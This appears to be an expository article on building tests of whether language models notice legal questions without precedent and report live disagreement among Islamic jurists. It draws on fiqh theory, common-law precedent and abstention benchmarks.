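# Testing whether language models recognise questions without precedent and keep analogical answers tentative

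## Settled, disputed and unprecedented questions in law

People now ask language models questions about religious and secular law. Many of these questions have an established answer. On others, recognised scholars have published conflicting answers, and a few have never come before any authority. A model can reply fluently to all of them. Testers can check a reply for correctness when the answer is established, but not when the question is unprecedented, because there is no ruling to compare it against. They can still test whether the model recognises that no ruling exists and presents its own answer as tentative.

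Most of the direct evidence on how language models handle settled, disputed and unprecedented legal questions comes from Islamic law, where jurists have for over a thousand years graded how well each ruling is established. Even there, little research exists. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, in *Advances in AI Systems on Islamic Knowledge Capabilities*, reviewed 160 papers from the past decade. They tagged 20 as work on jurisprudence and fatwas, and only 5 as work on the schools of law and their disagreements.

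### How jurists reach a ruling

Bhatia and colleagues define Islamic jurisprudence, or fiqh, as the human understanding of divine law. Its basic product is the ruling, a statement of what the law requires, permits or forbids in a kind of case. In classical Sunni theory, the jurist consults four main sources in order. The first is the Qur'an, and the second is the hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. Scholars examine each report's chain of transmitters to judge whether it is authentic. If neither source settles the case, the jurist looks for a consensus of qualified scholars. If there is none, the jurist turns to analogical reasoning (qiyas), which extends a ruling from a decided case to an undecided one because both share the feature that explains the ruling, called the operative cause ('illa). Sunni jurists also use further methods, such as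 appeals to public interest or custom, and disagree about their weight. In Twelver Shi'ism, the largest branch of Shi'i Islam, the majority tradition has reason instead of analogy as the fourth source.

Deriving a ruling from the sources where none is given is called independent reasoning (ijtihad), and Islamic legal tradition does not permit everyone to do it. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) describes ranks of competence ranging from the independent mujtahid, who derives rulings, through the mufti, who answers questioners, to the muqallid, who follows the rulings of others. A model that produces a new ruling is doing the work of a mujtahid, however it words its reply.

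Over time, jurists' methods and rulings developed into schools of law (madhhabs). Sunni Islam has four main schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and each regards the others as legitimate even where their rulings conflict. An ordinary Muslim with a practical problem usually encounters the law through a fatwa, a qualified jurist's non-binding answer to a particular questioner. Two muftis can give the same person opposite answers, and both answers can be legally legitimate.

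Muslim jurists grade evidence as well as rulings. Evidence is certain (qat'i) when it leaves no room for another reading and probable (zanni) when it does. Jurists judge transmission and meaning separately. Muslims hold the whole Qur'an to be certain in transmission, but a verse containing a word with two possible senses is only probable in meaning. Most hadith passed at some stage through a small number of transmitters, so jurists rate them probable in transmission even when the wording is plain. A conclusion by analogy is nearly always only probable, because the jurist must infer which feature of the decided case explains its ruling.

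Most of fiqh rests on probable evidence, yet jurists expect believers to act on it and the handbooks of the schools state such rulings flatly, so "probable" here is far from "doubtful". A test that demanded a hedge on every probable ruling would penalise models for writing as jurists do. The more useful quantity is support, meaning how well established an answer is, which ranges from explicit text or consensus down to a single untested analogy. A probable ruling that a school has taught and defended for centuries has far more support than a new analogy.

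### Precedent in the common law

In common-law countries such as England, the United States and Singapore, a court must follow the decision of a higher court in its own jurisdiction, known as binding precedent, when the facts match in the respects that mattered to that decision. Decisions from other jurisdictions, and remarks in a judgment that were not necessary to its outcome, are persuasive authority, which a court may follow but does not have to. When no court in the jurisdiction has decided the point, lawyers call it a case of first impression, and the judge reasons from general principles, analogies and any persuasive authority.

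In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mistake undid contracts in which automated programs had traded cryptocurrency with each other at roughly 250 times the market price. It upheld the trades. Because the programs were deterministic, always doing the same thing with the same inputs, the court looked to the state of mind of the person who had programmed them. Lower courts in Singapore must follow that reasoning on matching facts, and an English judge may find it persuasive. But a sale by a system whose programmer could not have foreseen its conduct might still be a case of first impression in either country.

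So whether a question is new depends on the tradition or jurisdiction, in Islamic law as in the common law. The two differ more in how they settle questions. A supreme court can resolve a conflict between lower courts, but no Sunni institution can do the same for the four schools, and disagreements among them have lasted since the Middle Ages. A judge must decide a case of first impression, and the decision may then bind other courts. A mufti may decline to answer a new question, and other jurists are free to reject a fatwa on it.

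### Four running questions

Four questions serve as examples throughout, each with a different level of support.

The *wine question* is whether a healthy adult Muslim may drink grape wine for pleasure. The Qur'an (5:90) tells believers to shun wine, hadith repeat the prohibition, and jurists of all the schools agree on it. The exact wording matters because early Hanafi jurists confined the Qur'anic word for wine to fermented grape juice and treated small amounts of certain other fermented drinks more leniently. The answer to "is all alcohol forbidden in any amount?" has therefore been less settled than the answer about grape wine.

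The *touch question* asks whether touching a person of the other sex breaks ritual purity, the state a Muslim must be in to pray. The relevant Qur'anic verse (5:6), which is certain in transmission but only probable in meaning, discusses washing before prayer and mentions men who have "touched" women. Shafi'i jurists take the word literally, so they hold that skin contact between a man and a woman who are not close relatives breaks purity. Hanafi jurists read it as a euphemism for intercourse, so they hold that ordinary touch does not. Maliki and Hanbali jurists generally say it depends on desire or pleasure. Presenting any one of these rulings alone as "the Islamic position" misinforms the reader.

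The *cryptocurrency question* is whether a Muslim may buy and hold cryptocurrency. Egypt's state fatwa office came out against bitcoin around the start of 2018. The Shariah council of Malaysia's securities regulator accepted trading on registered exchanges in 2020, and in 2021 Indonesia's national council of scholars forbade cryptocurrency as money but allowed trading in some tokens with an underlying asset. The question counts as disputed because these authorities conflict, but their positions have not been refined over centuries, and a jurist's answer may depend on what a particular token does.

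For the unprecedented case an obvious candidate is a sale that an AI agent concludes on terms its owner never saw. (An AI agent is a language model set up to take actions, such as placing orders, for a user.) It sounds new. It is no longer safely so:

- Al-Rifa'i (2025), in *Concluding contracts by means of a robot and a smart agent*, covers the ruling on commercial contracts made through a smart agent, and judges a "smart marriage contract" valid.
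- Salih (2026), in *The Impact of Contracting through an Intelligent Agent*, examines how such contracting affects three rights to cancel a sale. One of them, the option of inspection, protects a buyer who has not seen the goods, which is close to the position of an owner who has not seen the terms.
- Azmi, Haris and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Digital Wakil*, ask whether an AI system can be a wakil at all, that is, an agent in the sense of Islamic contract law, which presupposes trust and accountability.

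Many jurists treat the software as a mere tool of its owner. Others have compared it to a slave who, under classical law, could trade with a master's permission.

Institutions have moved more slowly than individual scholars. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, adopted *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at Doha in May 2025. The resolution declares the development and use of AI permissible by default on six conditions, including a lawful purpose and transparency in use. It contains no ruling on contracts that AI systems make, and it recommends a study on whether AI could have legal personality. *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence* (Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the Shariah concerns that AI raises in Islamic finance as not yet fully addressed. A model that answered "scholars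 have begun to discuss this and have not settled it" would therefore be right, and a test would be wrong to score that reply as a failure to spot novelty, even though one could argue that a question stays novel until a recognised body has ruled and that journal articles by law professors do not count.

A narrower case avoids the problem. The *two-copies question* is whether a sale is binding when two copies of the same AI model, one acting for the seller and one for the buyer, conclude it on terms that neither owner saw. Classical jurists debated whether one person may act as agent for both sides of a sale. They had no occasion to ask whether two running copies of one program are one agent or two, and someone must answer that before their debate can be applied to this sale. The academy's resolution does not address the point, and neither do the abstracts of the studies by Al-Rifa'i, Salih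 and Azmi and colleagues. This is only modest evidence that the question has no precedent. Before relying on it, a tester would need jurists to search the fatwa collections in Arabic and the other main languages of Islamic scholarship, and to repeat the search whenever the test is rerun.

| Question | What an answer rests on | Status | An answer that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Qur'an, hadith, consensus | Settled | A flat statement |
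| Touch | A verse with two readings, and hadith | Disputed among the schools | Each school's ruling, with the school named |
| Cryptocurrency | Recent fatwas and council decisions that conflict | Disputed and recent | The main positions, who holds them, and that debate continues |
| Two copies | An analogy with one agent acting for both sides | Novel, as far as is known | A statement that no ruling is known, then a tentative analogy or an abstention |

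### The failure under test

The tests check whether a model answers the two-copies question with the certainty that suits the wine question. For example, it might reply, "In Islamic law this sale is void, because one agent may not represent both parties." The analogy is reasonable, and a jurist might one day reach the same conclusion, but the words "In Islamic law" imply that the law already contains this ruling. The answer's stated strength, meaning how settled it sounds, far exceeds its support. A grader who checked only whether the conclusion was defensible could miss this error.

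Mouhoub (2026), in the June survey *Islamic Large Language Models*, writes that a reliable system must distinguish direct textual evidence from juristic inference, acknowledge disagreement and avoid overconfident, fatwa-like answers. This reply breaks that requirement. Giving the model real sources does not guarantee any of this. Many systems use retrieval, in which software fetches relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. Mouhoub points out that a model may fetch a genuine verse and then use it to support a ruling for quite different circumstances, leaving out the "juristic bridge" that would connect the two. In the two-copies case, the missing bridge is an argument for the step from one human agent to two copies of a program.

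The survey also sorts models' hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, into seven levels: source, citation, attribution, legal, reasoning, madhhab and historical. Presenting a contested view as consensus, the characteristic error on the touch question, belongs to the madhhab level. The two-copies reply does not fit any level well. The legal level covers rulings without evidence or conditions, and the reasoning level covers real evidence applied to an unrelated case, but here the evidence may be real and the cases related. The reply's fault is that it does not indicate that the ruling is new. Mouhoub asks that future benchmarks evaluate uncertainty as well as accuracy, and that they distinguish false answers from valid minority opinions. The survey, which Mouhoub calls a draft, bases these proposals on the nature of Islamic scholarship and includes no experiment on whether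 models meet them.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), which tested how reliably models answer religious questions and whether they abstain, identifies completely new questions as a greater challenge because answering them takes independent reasoning from legal sources and principles. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) compared how several systems handle disputed rulings and found two of them more likely to recognise legitimate differences among scholars. That finding is relevant to the touch and cryptocurrency questions, but it doesn't show how a model would handle the two-copies question, since a model can be good at listing published positions and still invent one where none exists.

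*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a taxonomy of six failure categories. Each pairs a concept from classical jurisprudence with a known class of machine-learning failure, and the paper derives evaluation criteria for each. The abstract does not list the six categories, but it names the features that set fiqh apart: authenticated chains of transmission, codified schools of law, formal grades of certainty and institutionalised scholarly authority. The paper also connects open problems in Islamic law and AI with those in the reliability, calibration and alignment of language models, and concludes that fiqh is an underexplored test-bed for legal AI.

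A tester can use calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, with the grades of certainty on the wine question, because that question has a right answer. Nobody can say how often a model is right on the two-copies question, so someone has to judge how well the ruling is supported before the tester can compare that support with the confidence of the wording.

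## Testing whether a model notices that a question has no precedent

Testers need to know that the two-copies question is new before they can judge how tentatively a model should answer it. They can easily mistake other things for newness, such as a gap in the model's training or a passing mention of recent technology, and a test that confuses these with newness will reward the wrong behaviour.

### What makes a question novel

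A question is novel when no recognised authority in the relevant tradition has ruled on it and no existing rule plainly covers it. Both conditions depend on the tradition and the date. For example, the question in *Quoine* was novel in Singapore only until the courts there ruled on it.

An item's label also depends on who counts as an authority. A tester can include or exclude law professors but has to record the choice, because it determines whether a question about a sale by an AI agent on unseen terms still counts as novel.

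An obscure question has an answer that the model hasn't learned. Suppose a judge in Fez ruled in the 1700s on a quarrel over a shared irrigation channel, and the ruling survives only in a printed collection that is in no model's training data. A model that replies "no jurist has ruled on this" is wrong, because it treats a gap in its training data as a gap in the legal tradition. "I know of no ruling on this" would be true, and a scorer should distinguish between the two replies.

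A disputed question differs from one without precedent because it already has competing answers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hard legal question as one on which competent experts are likely to disagree, and uses appeal decisions with at least one dissent to find such questions. But a split decision is still a ruling, so the question is no longer novel in the courts that must follow it. A novel question also need not be hard, since every jurist who heard about the two copies might reach the same conclusion.

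Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose scoring legal answers by whether real authority supports each claim. Their label "unsettled" covers both conflicting authority and the lack of any controlling authority. A novelty test has to separate these two cases, because a model should report the competing positions on the cryptocurrency question but has none to report on the two-copies question.

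Other questions are unanswerable because of how the user put them. "Why did the International Islamic Fiqh Academy forbid all use of AI?" has a false premise, since the academy declared AI permissible on conditions. The benchmark IslamicLegalBench includes false-premise questions on Islamic law. "Is my sale valid?" lacks the facts that a jurist would need. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that models should decline to answer, separates underspecified questions from questions whose answers are unknown. More detail about the situation would make only the first kind answerable. This distinction carries over well to law, so a tester can add the missing facts and see whether a jurist can then cite a rule.

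Finally, a question can seem new only because its details are new. Perhaps no authority has ever ruled on grape wine delivered by drone, but any jurist would immediately say that the rule on grape wine covers it. The second condition in the definition excludes such questions, which would otherwise be the easiest way to fill a test with questions that only seem unprecedented.

### The moon-sighting telegrams

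A historical case shows how hard it can be to decide whether an existing rule "plainly covers" a question. Muslims begin and end the fast of Ramadan by the sighting of the new crescent moon, and for most of Islamic history people brought news of a sighting in person. The telegraph could carry it between cities almost instantly. Drawing on a book by the historian Junaid Quadri, Fazal recounts in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* how jurists then had to ask what kind of thing a telegram was. Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, then head of the sharia court in Alexandria and later Mufti of Egypt, wrote a treatise on the standing of religious reports that arrived by telegraph.

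Before the first fatwa on the subject, the question clearly met the first condition. Whether it met the second is harder to judge. Jurists already had rules for testimony and for other reports of religious matters. If a telegram was obviously one or the other, an existing rule covered it and the question was a new form of an old one. But a telegram passed through clerks whom the recipient had never met, and the recipient could not see or question the witness, so someone had to argue that one of the rules applied.

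That suggests a working test. A rule plainly covers a case when competent jurists would apply it without having to argue that it applies. The telegraph question was novel by this test. Al-Muti'i's treatise is some evidence for that, although jurists also write treatises on settled matters.

The case also involved an older question, whether a sighting of the crescent in one city binds people in another, which the schools of Islamic law dispute. Fazal points out that disagreements over sightings long predated the telegraph. The new question was whether a telegram can prove that a sighting took place. Each question needs its own test item, because a tester who combined them could not say what a correct reply was.

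A question stops being novel once someone has ruled on it, even if the answer remains unsettled. Fazal also describes a South Asian Hanafi mufti who first held that a loudspeaker invalidated prayer and later allowed its use but discouraged it. His first fatwa gave the question a precedent, but the answer could not yet be called well supported. Test items therefore need separate labels for novelty and support.

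Islamic jurists call newly arising issues that require independent reasoning *nawazil*. Searching for that term is not a reliable way to find test questions without precedent, because books of *nawazil* record jurists' answers, and issues keep the name long after jurists have answered them. For example, the Saudi scholar Bakr Abu Zayd discussed resuscitation and the definition of death as *nawazil*, so a model would be wrong to call those questions unprecedented today.

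### Building the test items

Testers can draw candidate questions from four places, and each has its own way of going wrong.

A model cannot have memorised a ruling issued after its training data was collected, but a question that had no precedent at the cut-off may have one by the time of the test. If a fatwa council answered the question a month after the cut-off, a model that replies "no ruling exists" is wrong, and a scorer who misses the ruling will credit the model with recognising an unprecedented question. Recent material can also leak into training data. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used 30 recent free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights after early experiments showed that models memorise cases, especially popular ones. Using recent cases reduced the overlap with training data but did not fully remove it.

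Testers can use cases that a court itself calls **cases of first impression**. In these cases a judge has already searched for a precedent, helped by opposing lawyers with every reason to find one. The tester gives the model the facts as they stood before the judgment and asks what the law was on that date. The prompt must state the date because the judgment has since created a precedent. The model may also have read the judgment in training. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used 500 questions from split American decisions, and changed names and other identifying facts because models had almost certainly seen the originals. Changing names helps less when the facts are unusual, as they tend to be in cases of first impression. Judges also use "first impression" for questions that are new to their own court but that several other courts have already decided.

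**Agendas of Islamic law academies.** Academies often put a matter on the agenda because muftis have already given conflicting answers, which makes the question disputed. An agenda heading such as "artificial intelligence" also covers dozens of separate questions, and a resolution at the end of the session may settle some of them. Requests for further study are a better source of open questions. The Fiqh Academy's 2025 recommendation to study whether AI could have legal personality is evidence that the academy regards that question as open, although individual scholars may have published answers.

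The tester can build matched pairs by taking a question that a rule covers and changing one fact so that the rule no longer plainly applies. For example, in a pair set just before the first fatwa on the telegraph, a witness reports the crescent moon to a judge in person in one version and by telegram in the other. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) used this design outside law, pairing a solvable language puzzle with a version made unsolvable by deleting a single example. If a model answers the covered version and flags only the other, the changed fact must have made the difference.

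The edit may change less than the tester thinks. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, contains questions that its makers rewrote to be unanswerable. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) audited some of them and found one that was still answerable. It was about how many network technologies existed before 1973, and the accompanying passage still gave the number as about twenty. In law, a programmer may think an edit is decisive when a jurist would consider it irrelevant, so an expert has to label the edited version afresh.

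The two-copies question is hard to pair because going from two human agents to two copies of a model changes both what the agents are and whether they are separate. A tester would need an intermediate item in which two different AI systems conclude the sale. If jurists say that nobody has ruled on that item either, the use of copies is not the only thing that makes the original question new.

A question's vocabulary can also reveal the expected answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained a simple classifier on the words of the questions in SelfAware, a 2023 set of answerable and unanswerable questions. It scored a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one 87% of the time (an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing). The same method reached only 0.59 on questions that users had posted to a single forum, some with false premises. If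 every novel item in a legal test mentions AI and every settled item mentions wine or washing, a model could score well by reacting to the word "AI".

Putting this together, a tester could build the set as follows:

1. Fix the tradition, the date and the list of authorities that count.
2. Write each candidate with enough facts that no jurist would need to ask for more.
3. Add a covered twin, and mix in obscure, disputed, defective and new-dress questions as controls.
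4. Have jurists search for existing rulings and label every item, which is costly because they are trying to prove an absence.
5. Run a word-based classifier on the finished set, and rewrite items if it can pick out the novel ones.
6. Ask each model separately for the rule in the nearest decided case.
7. Repeat the search before each new run, and relabel any item on which someone has since ruled.

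The sixth step deals with models that call a question new only because they don't know the related cases and debates. A model that doesn't know the classical debate about one agent acting for both sides has no basis for calling the two-copies question new, even if it happens to be right. The main prompt can also require the model to name the closest decided case and the fact that distinguishes the question from it, which a model that is only guessing can rarely do well.

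Relabelling complicates comparisons over time, because a model tested on the 35 surviving items in 2027 has taken a different test from one tested on all 40 in 2026. As a partial remedy, Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest storing the version of each source that was current on the item's date. The old item then remains usable as a question about the law on that date, provided the prompt gives the date and the model cannot look up later rulings.

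### Scoring the flags

In an illustrative test of 200 questions, 40 are novel. The model flags 30 of those as novel, along with 32 of the other 160. Sensitivity, the share of novel questions it flags, is 30/40, or 75%. Specificity, the share of other questions it leaves unflagged, is 128/160, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged questions that are novel, is 30/62, or 48%, so about half of the model's claims that a question has no precedent are wrong.

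| Model | Novel flagged (of 40) | Others flagged (of 160) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 30 | 32 | 75% | 80% | 48% | 79% |
| Calls everything new | 40 | 160 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Calls nothing new | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | undefined | 80% |

The test has to include questions that are not novel, and the score has to count false flags against the model. Otherwise, a model that flags every question as novel would get a perfect score, even though its flags are useless. If 20% of questions are novel, a question flagged by this model still has only a 20% chance of being novel. Plain accuracy is also a poor score, because a model that never flags anything would get 80%, one percentage point more than the example model. The average of sensitivity and specificity works better because it gives the example model 77.5%, but only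 50% to a model that always flags or never flags.

The two errors may not be equally bad. Telling a user that an invented ruling is established law seems worse than sending the user to look for a ruling that turns out to exist. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, a study of legal citation, handles a similar imbalance by multiplying the number of wrong citations by a weight *k* and adding the number of unnecessary referrals to a human. With missed novelties in place of wrong citations, the example model's total penalty is 10*k* + 32, and the penalty for the model that calls everything new is always 160. The example model's penalty is only 82 when *k* is 5, but it exceeds 160 when *k* is above 12.8, so a tester who wants to weight missed novelties that heavily should also set a minimum specificity. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of *k* for legal research.

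The prompt can push a model towards calling every question new. When Wagner told models to check the premises of each question, they challenged sound premises as well as false ones, with 57% false challenges. The models were small, at 2 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Still, a tester who adds "say so if this question is unprecedented" to the prompt should expect more false flags, and should also run the test without that sentence.

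An overall specificity of 80% can also hide which kinds of question the model wrongly flags. Suppose the 160 other questions consist of 32 plainly settled ones and 32 of each kind of control. The 32 false flags could then be exactly the 32 obscure questions. That model would be flagging gaps in its own knowledge without recognising anything about the law, yet it would have the same overall figures as a model whose mistakes were spread evenly. Testers should therefore publish the false-flag rate for each kind of question. They should also publish the uncertainty, because with only 40 novel items, a measured sensitivity of 75% is compatible with a true value from about 60% to 86%.

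Precision will be much lower in ordinary use than in the test, because few real questions are novel. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024) cites the American judge Benjamin Cardozo on how rare cases of first impression are, even among those that reach court. Suppose 1% of users' questions are novel. Out of 10,000 questions, the example model would correctly flag 75 and wrongly flag 1,980, so under 4% of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to rise from 80% to above 99%. Users who saw 26 wrong flags for every correct one would soon learn to ignore them all.

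### Tests of questions that nobody can answer

Researchers outside law have tested models on unanswerable questions for several years. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced the SelfAware dataset. Three analysts reviewed 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora, and the dataset includes the 1,032 that all three judged unanswerable. It also includes 2,337 answerable questions chosen for their similarity in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

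Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, built a larger set called Known-Unknown Questions. Crowd workers wrote 3,437 questions without definite answers, in six categories that include unsolved problems, controversial questions, false assumptions and ambiguity, and the researchers matched them with 3,447 answerable ones. GPT-4 told the two groups apart with an F1 score of 0.762 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, with a maximum of 1). Fine-tuning on the set raised the F1 score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama chat model from 0.545 to 0.788, but made its answers to the answerable questions slightly worse.

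Although this set is large, some of its labels are questionable. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* audited the part that AbstentionBench reuses and found 17.2% of the items suspicious. Some open-ended questions were labelled "unknown" although a model should answer them with caveats. Legal test sets could have the same problem, because a jurist can often say something useful about a novel question.

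Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets, and found that training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models generally did poorly except on questions with unknown answers, and scores on one set of these, BIG-Bench Known Unknowns, were nearly perfect. The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of them now old, so the averages are weak evidence about current systems.

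The near-perfect result is also less encouraging for law than it looks. Amayuelas and colleagues counted only 46 known-unknown questions in BIG-Bench, and questions of this type, such as when the next financial crisis will come, often look unanswerable. The two-copies question, by contrast, looks like an ordinary question about sales, and a model could answer it by drawing on a related classical debate. AbstentionBench also counts an answer as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, so a model that declared the sale void and told the user to consult a scholar might count as abstaining.

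Another limitation of AbstentionBench, raised in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), is that it sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. It has no category for questions that have an answer beyond the model's abilities. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench to fill this gap. For each of more than 3,500 questions, a model must answer, say that the question has no unique answer, or say that the answer exists but is beyond its abilities.

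The 18 models they tested were much better at finding fault with the question than at recognising their own limits. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 on the first and 29.0 on the second. Reasoning sometimes made this worse. With its thinking mode on, the largest Qwen3 model solved slightly more of the reasoning problems, but its score for recognising its own limits on them fell from 84.8 to 0. Ren and colleagues suspect that such models come to treat problems as solvable, and call the question flawed when they cannot find a solution. In law, that habit would lead a model to call obscure questions novel. No one has yet checked whether it does, and UA-Bench counts any question without a unique answer as flawed or incomplete, even though a novel legal question can be complete and clear.

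In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve questions that nobody had answered. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites. Rules on age, views and votes cut these to 33,916, language models reduced them to 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500. The best model's answers passed an automated check on 15% of the questions. Across all models, answers to 144 questions passed, but when people checked 91 of these, only 10 were correct. A common fault was citing works that don't exist.

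UQ gives a model credit for solving a question but none for noticing that it is unsolved. Legal tests could still adopt two of its practices. Nie and colleagues require a question to have gone unanswered for at least two years, which excludes those that are merely recent, and they check for new answers so they can remove solved questions. However, UQ's filters would exclude most novel legal questions, because they keep only questions with an objective, verifiable answer. An unsolved mathematics problem generally has such an answer already, but the question of the two-copies sale may have none until a jurist rules on it.

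### Tests of missing legal authority

As of October 2026, searches of preprints have found no test built on cases of first impression, though one may exist in law journals or elsewhere. The closest experiment is Demir's, which uses CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from American judgments. For each passage, the model must choose from five options what an earlier case decided. Demir added a "none of these" option to all 5,314 items. In 1,670 of them, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" was the correct answer.

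The six text-generating models Demir tried still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items. The most cautious system, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, and it wrongly picked a holding in 30%. But it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the items where the right holding was present, while each of the text-generating models did so in fewer than 8%. That gives Jev a sensitivity of about 70% and a specificity of about 74%. Demir ran the text-generating models at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones.

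These figures measure whether a model notices that the right option is missing from a list. In every item, the earlier court did decide something, and a lawyer could look it up. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) has the same limitation. It makes legal questions unanswerable by removing the relevant passages from the model's material, and then treats an abstention as better than a fluent answer. The removed passages still contain the law on the point. A model could learn to do well on both tasks by comparing a question with the text it is given. That skill would help with the two-copies question only if the text included everything jurists have ruled.

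Taranukhin and Shwartz's scoring rules address legal novelty more closely than their data does. The rules would penalise a model for presenting an analogy as controlling law, but would accept the same analogy if the model marked it as an argument and disclosed contrary authority. Taranukhin and Shwartz also want benchmark builders to pair each prompt with a near miss that differs in a fact such as the date or the type of party. Their pilot has six prompts, each with three handwritten answers, and does not evaluate any deployed model.

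Tests of this kind are even scarcer for Islamic law. *Sacred or Synthetic?* restricts its dataset, FiqhQA, to established rulings of the four Sunni schools, so the dataset has no questions where the correct answer is that no ruling exists.

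## Testing whether a model reports live disagreement among scholars

Whether a model reports disagreement is easier to test than whether it recognises a new question, because the tester can check the reply against the record of who has ruled what. If a reply about whether touch breaks ritual purity leaves out the Hanafis, the tester can see the omission without deciding which ruling is right. Several studies have touched on how models report disagreement, although most measured something slightly different from what a user needs.

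### Disagreement among experts and uncertainty in the model

A model can be unsure of an answer even when scholars agree on it. The Qur'an (4:12) gives a widow an eighth of her husband's estate if he left children and a quarter if he did not, and all four Sunni schools apply this. If a weak model wavers between an eighth and a quarter, it has a gap in its knowledge, and its wavering is no evidence of a legal dispute. Scholars do disagree about whether touching a woman breaks a man's ablution, and a well-informed model can state with certainty that Shafi'i and Hanafi jurists hold opposite views.

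| | Scholars agree (the widow's share) | Scholars differ (the touch question) |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the law | "If he left children, she inherits an eighth." | "Shafi'i jurists say touch breaks purity, and Hanafi jurists say it does not." |
| The model does not know the law | "It is an eighth or a quarter, and I am not sure which." | "I do not know whether the schools agree on this." |

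A vague reply such as "opinions vary" can mean several different things. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, argues that language models easily conflate uncertainty from thin training data with real disagreement among jurists, so a user cannot tell them apart. An invented answer, a weak hadith and a contested but well-established position may look equally authoritative. Ahmad also thinks that most Islamic chatbots aim for a single fluent answer, which makes a dispute look like a consensus. The paper is conceptual and has no measurements.

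A tester can distinguish a model that leaves out a dispute from one that lacks knowledge of the law by asking each question many times in two forms, one asking for the ruling and the other asking what each school holds. Suppose that in 20 runs a model answers 12 times that touch breaks purity and 8 times that it does not, yet gives each school's ruling correctly whenever asked. That model has the information about the dispute but leaves it out. If its account of the schools also changes from run to run, it lacks knowledge of the law. Better sources might help in that case, but would do little for a model that already describes the schools correctly.

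### Whether a disputed question has one right answer

Muslim jurists call disagreement *ikhtilaf*, and Ahmad describes it as an expected and often productive result of principled interpretation. Jurists have long disputed what it implies about truth. One camp held that every qualified jurist is correct. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111), the best-known defender of this view, argued that where no decisive text exists, God has not fixed a ruling in advance for jurists to find. Each jurist must then follow whatever he judges most probable after a sincere effort.

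The other camp held that one answer is right and the rest are mistaken. Its members cited a hadith in which a judge who strives and gets the answer right earns two rewards, while one who strives and errs earns one, which seems to assume that judges can err. Both camps discussed the traveller who cannot tell which way Mecca lies. Al-Ghazali's opponents argued that Mecca lies in one direction, so a traveller who faces another has missed it, though God excuses the error. His own side argued that God requires only that the traveller face the direction that careful judgment picks out.

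Neither camp extended this tolerance to unqualified people or to questions where the evidence is certain. For example, nobody thought a jurist who allowed grape wine would be correct.

Legal philosophers had a similar argument in the twentieth century. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), held that a general rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe of cases that its wording doesn't settle. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. A judge who rules on the toy car has to choose, and so makes new law. Ronald Dworkin replied that judges in hard cases are still looking for an answer that is already law. One of his examples was *Riggs v Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. New York's statute on wills had no rule about murderers, but the court refused him the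 inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin counted such principles as part of the law, and believed that a judge who weighed them all perfectly would nearly always find one right answer, even if real judges never agreed on what it was.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave models American appeals that had split the judges and checked whether each model picked the side that won. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 46.4%. A tester can't treat these percentages as shares of correct answers on either Dworkin's view or Hart's. For Dworkin, the majority's verdict is only fallible evidence of the correct answer, and the dissenting judge may have been right. Hart thought such cases often have no correct answer until the court chooses one, in which case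 the score partly measures how well a model predicts the court's choice.

The same problem affects benchmarks on Islamic law that accept one answer per question. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) describes the benchmark IslamicFaithQA as having a single reference answer for each item. That format suits the wine question. On the touch question, al-Ghazali would say that the format marks correct answers wrong, and his opponents would say that the tester cannot know which school's answer to put in the key.

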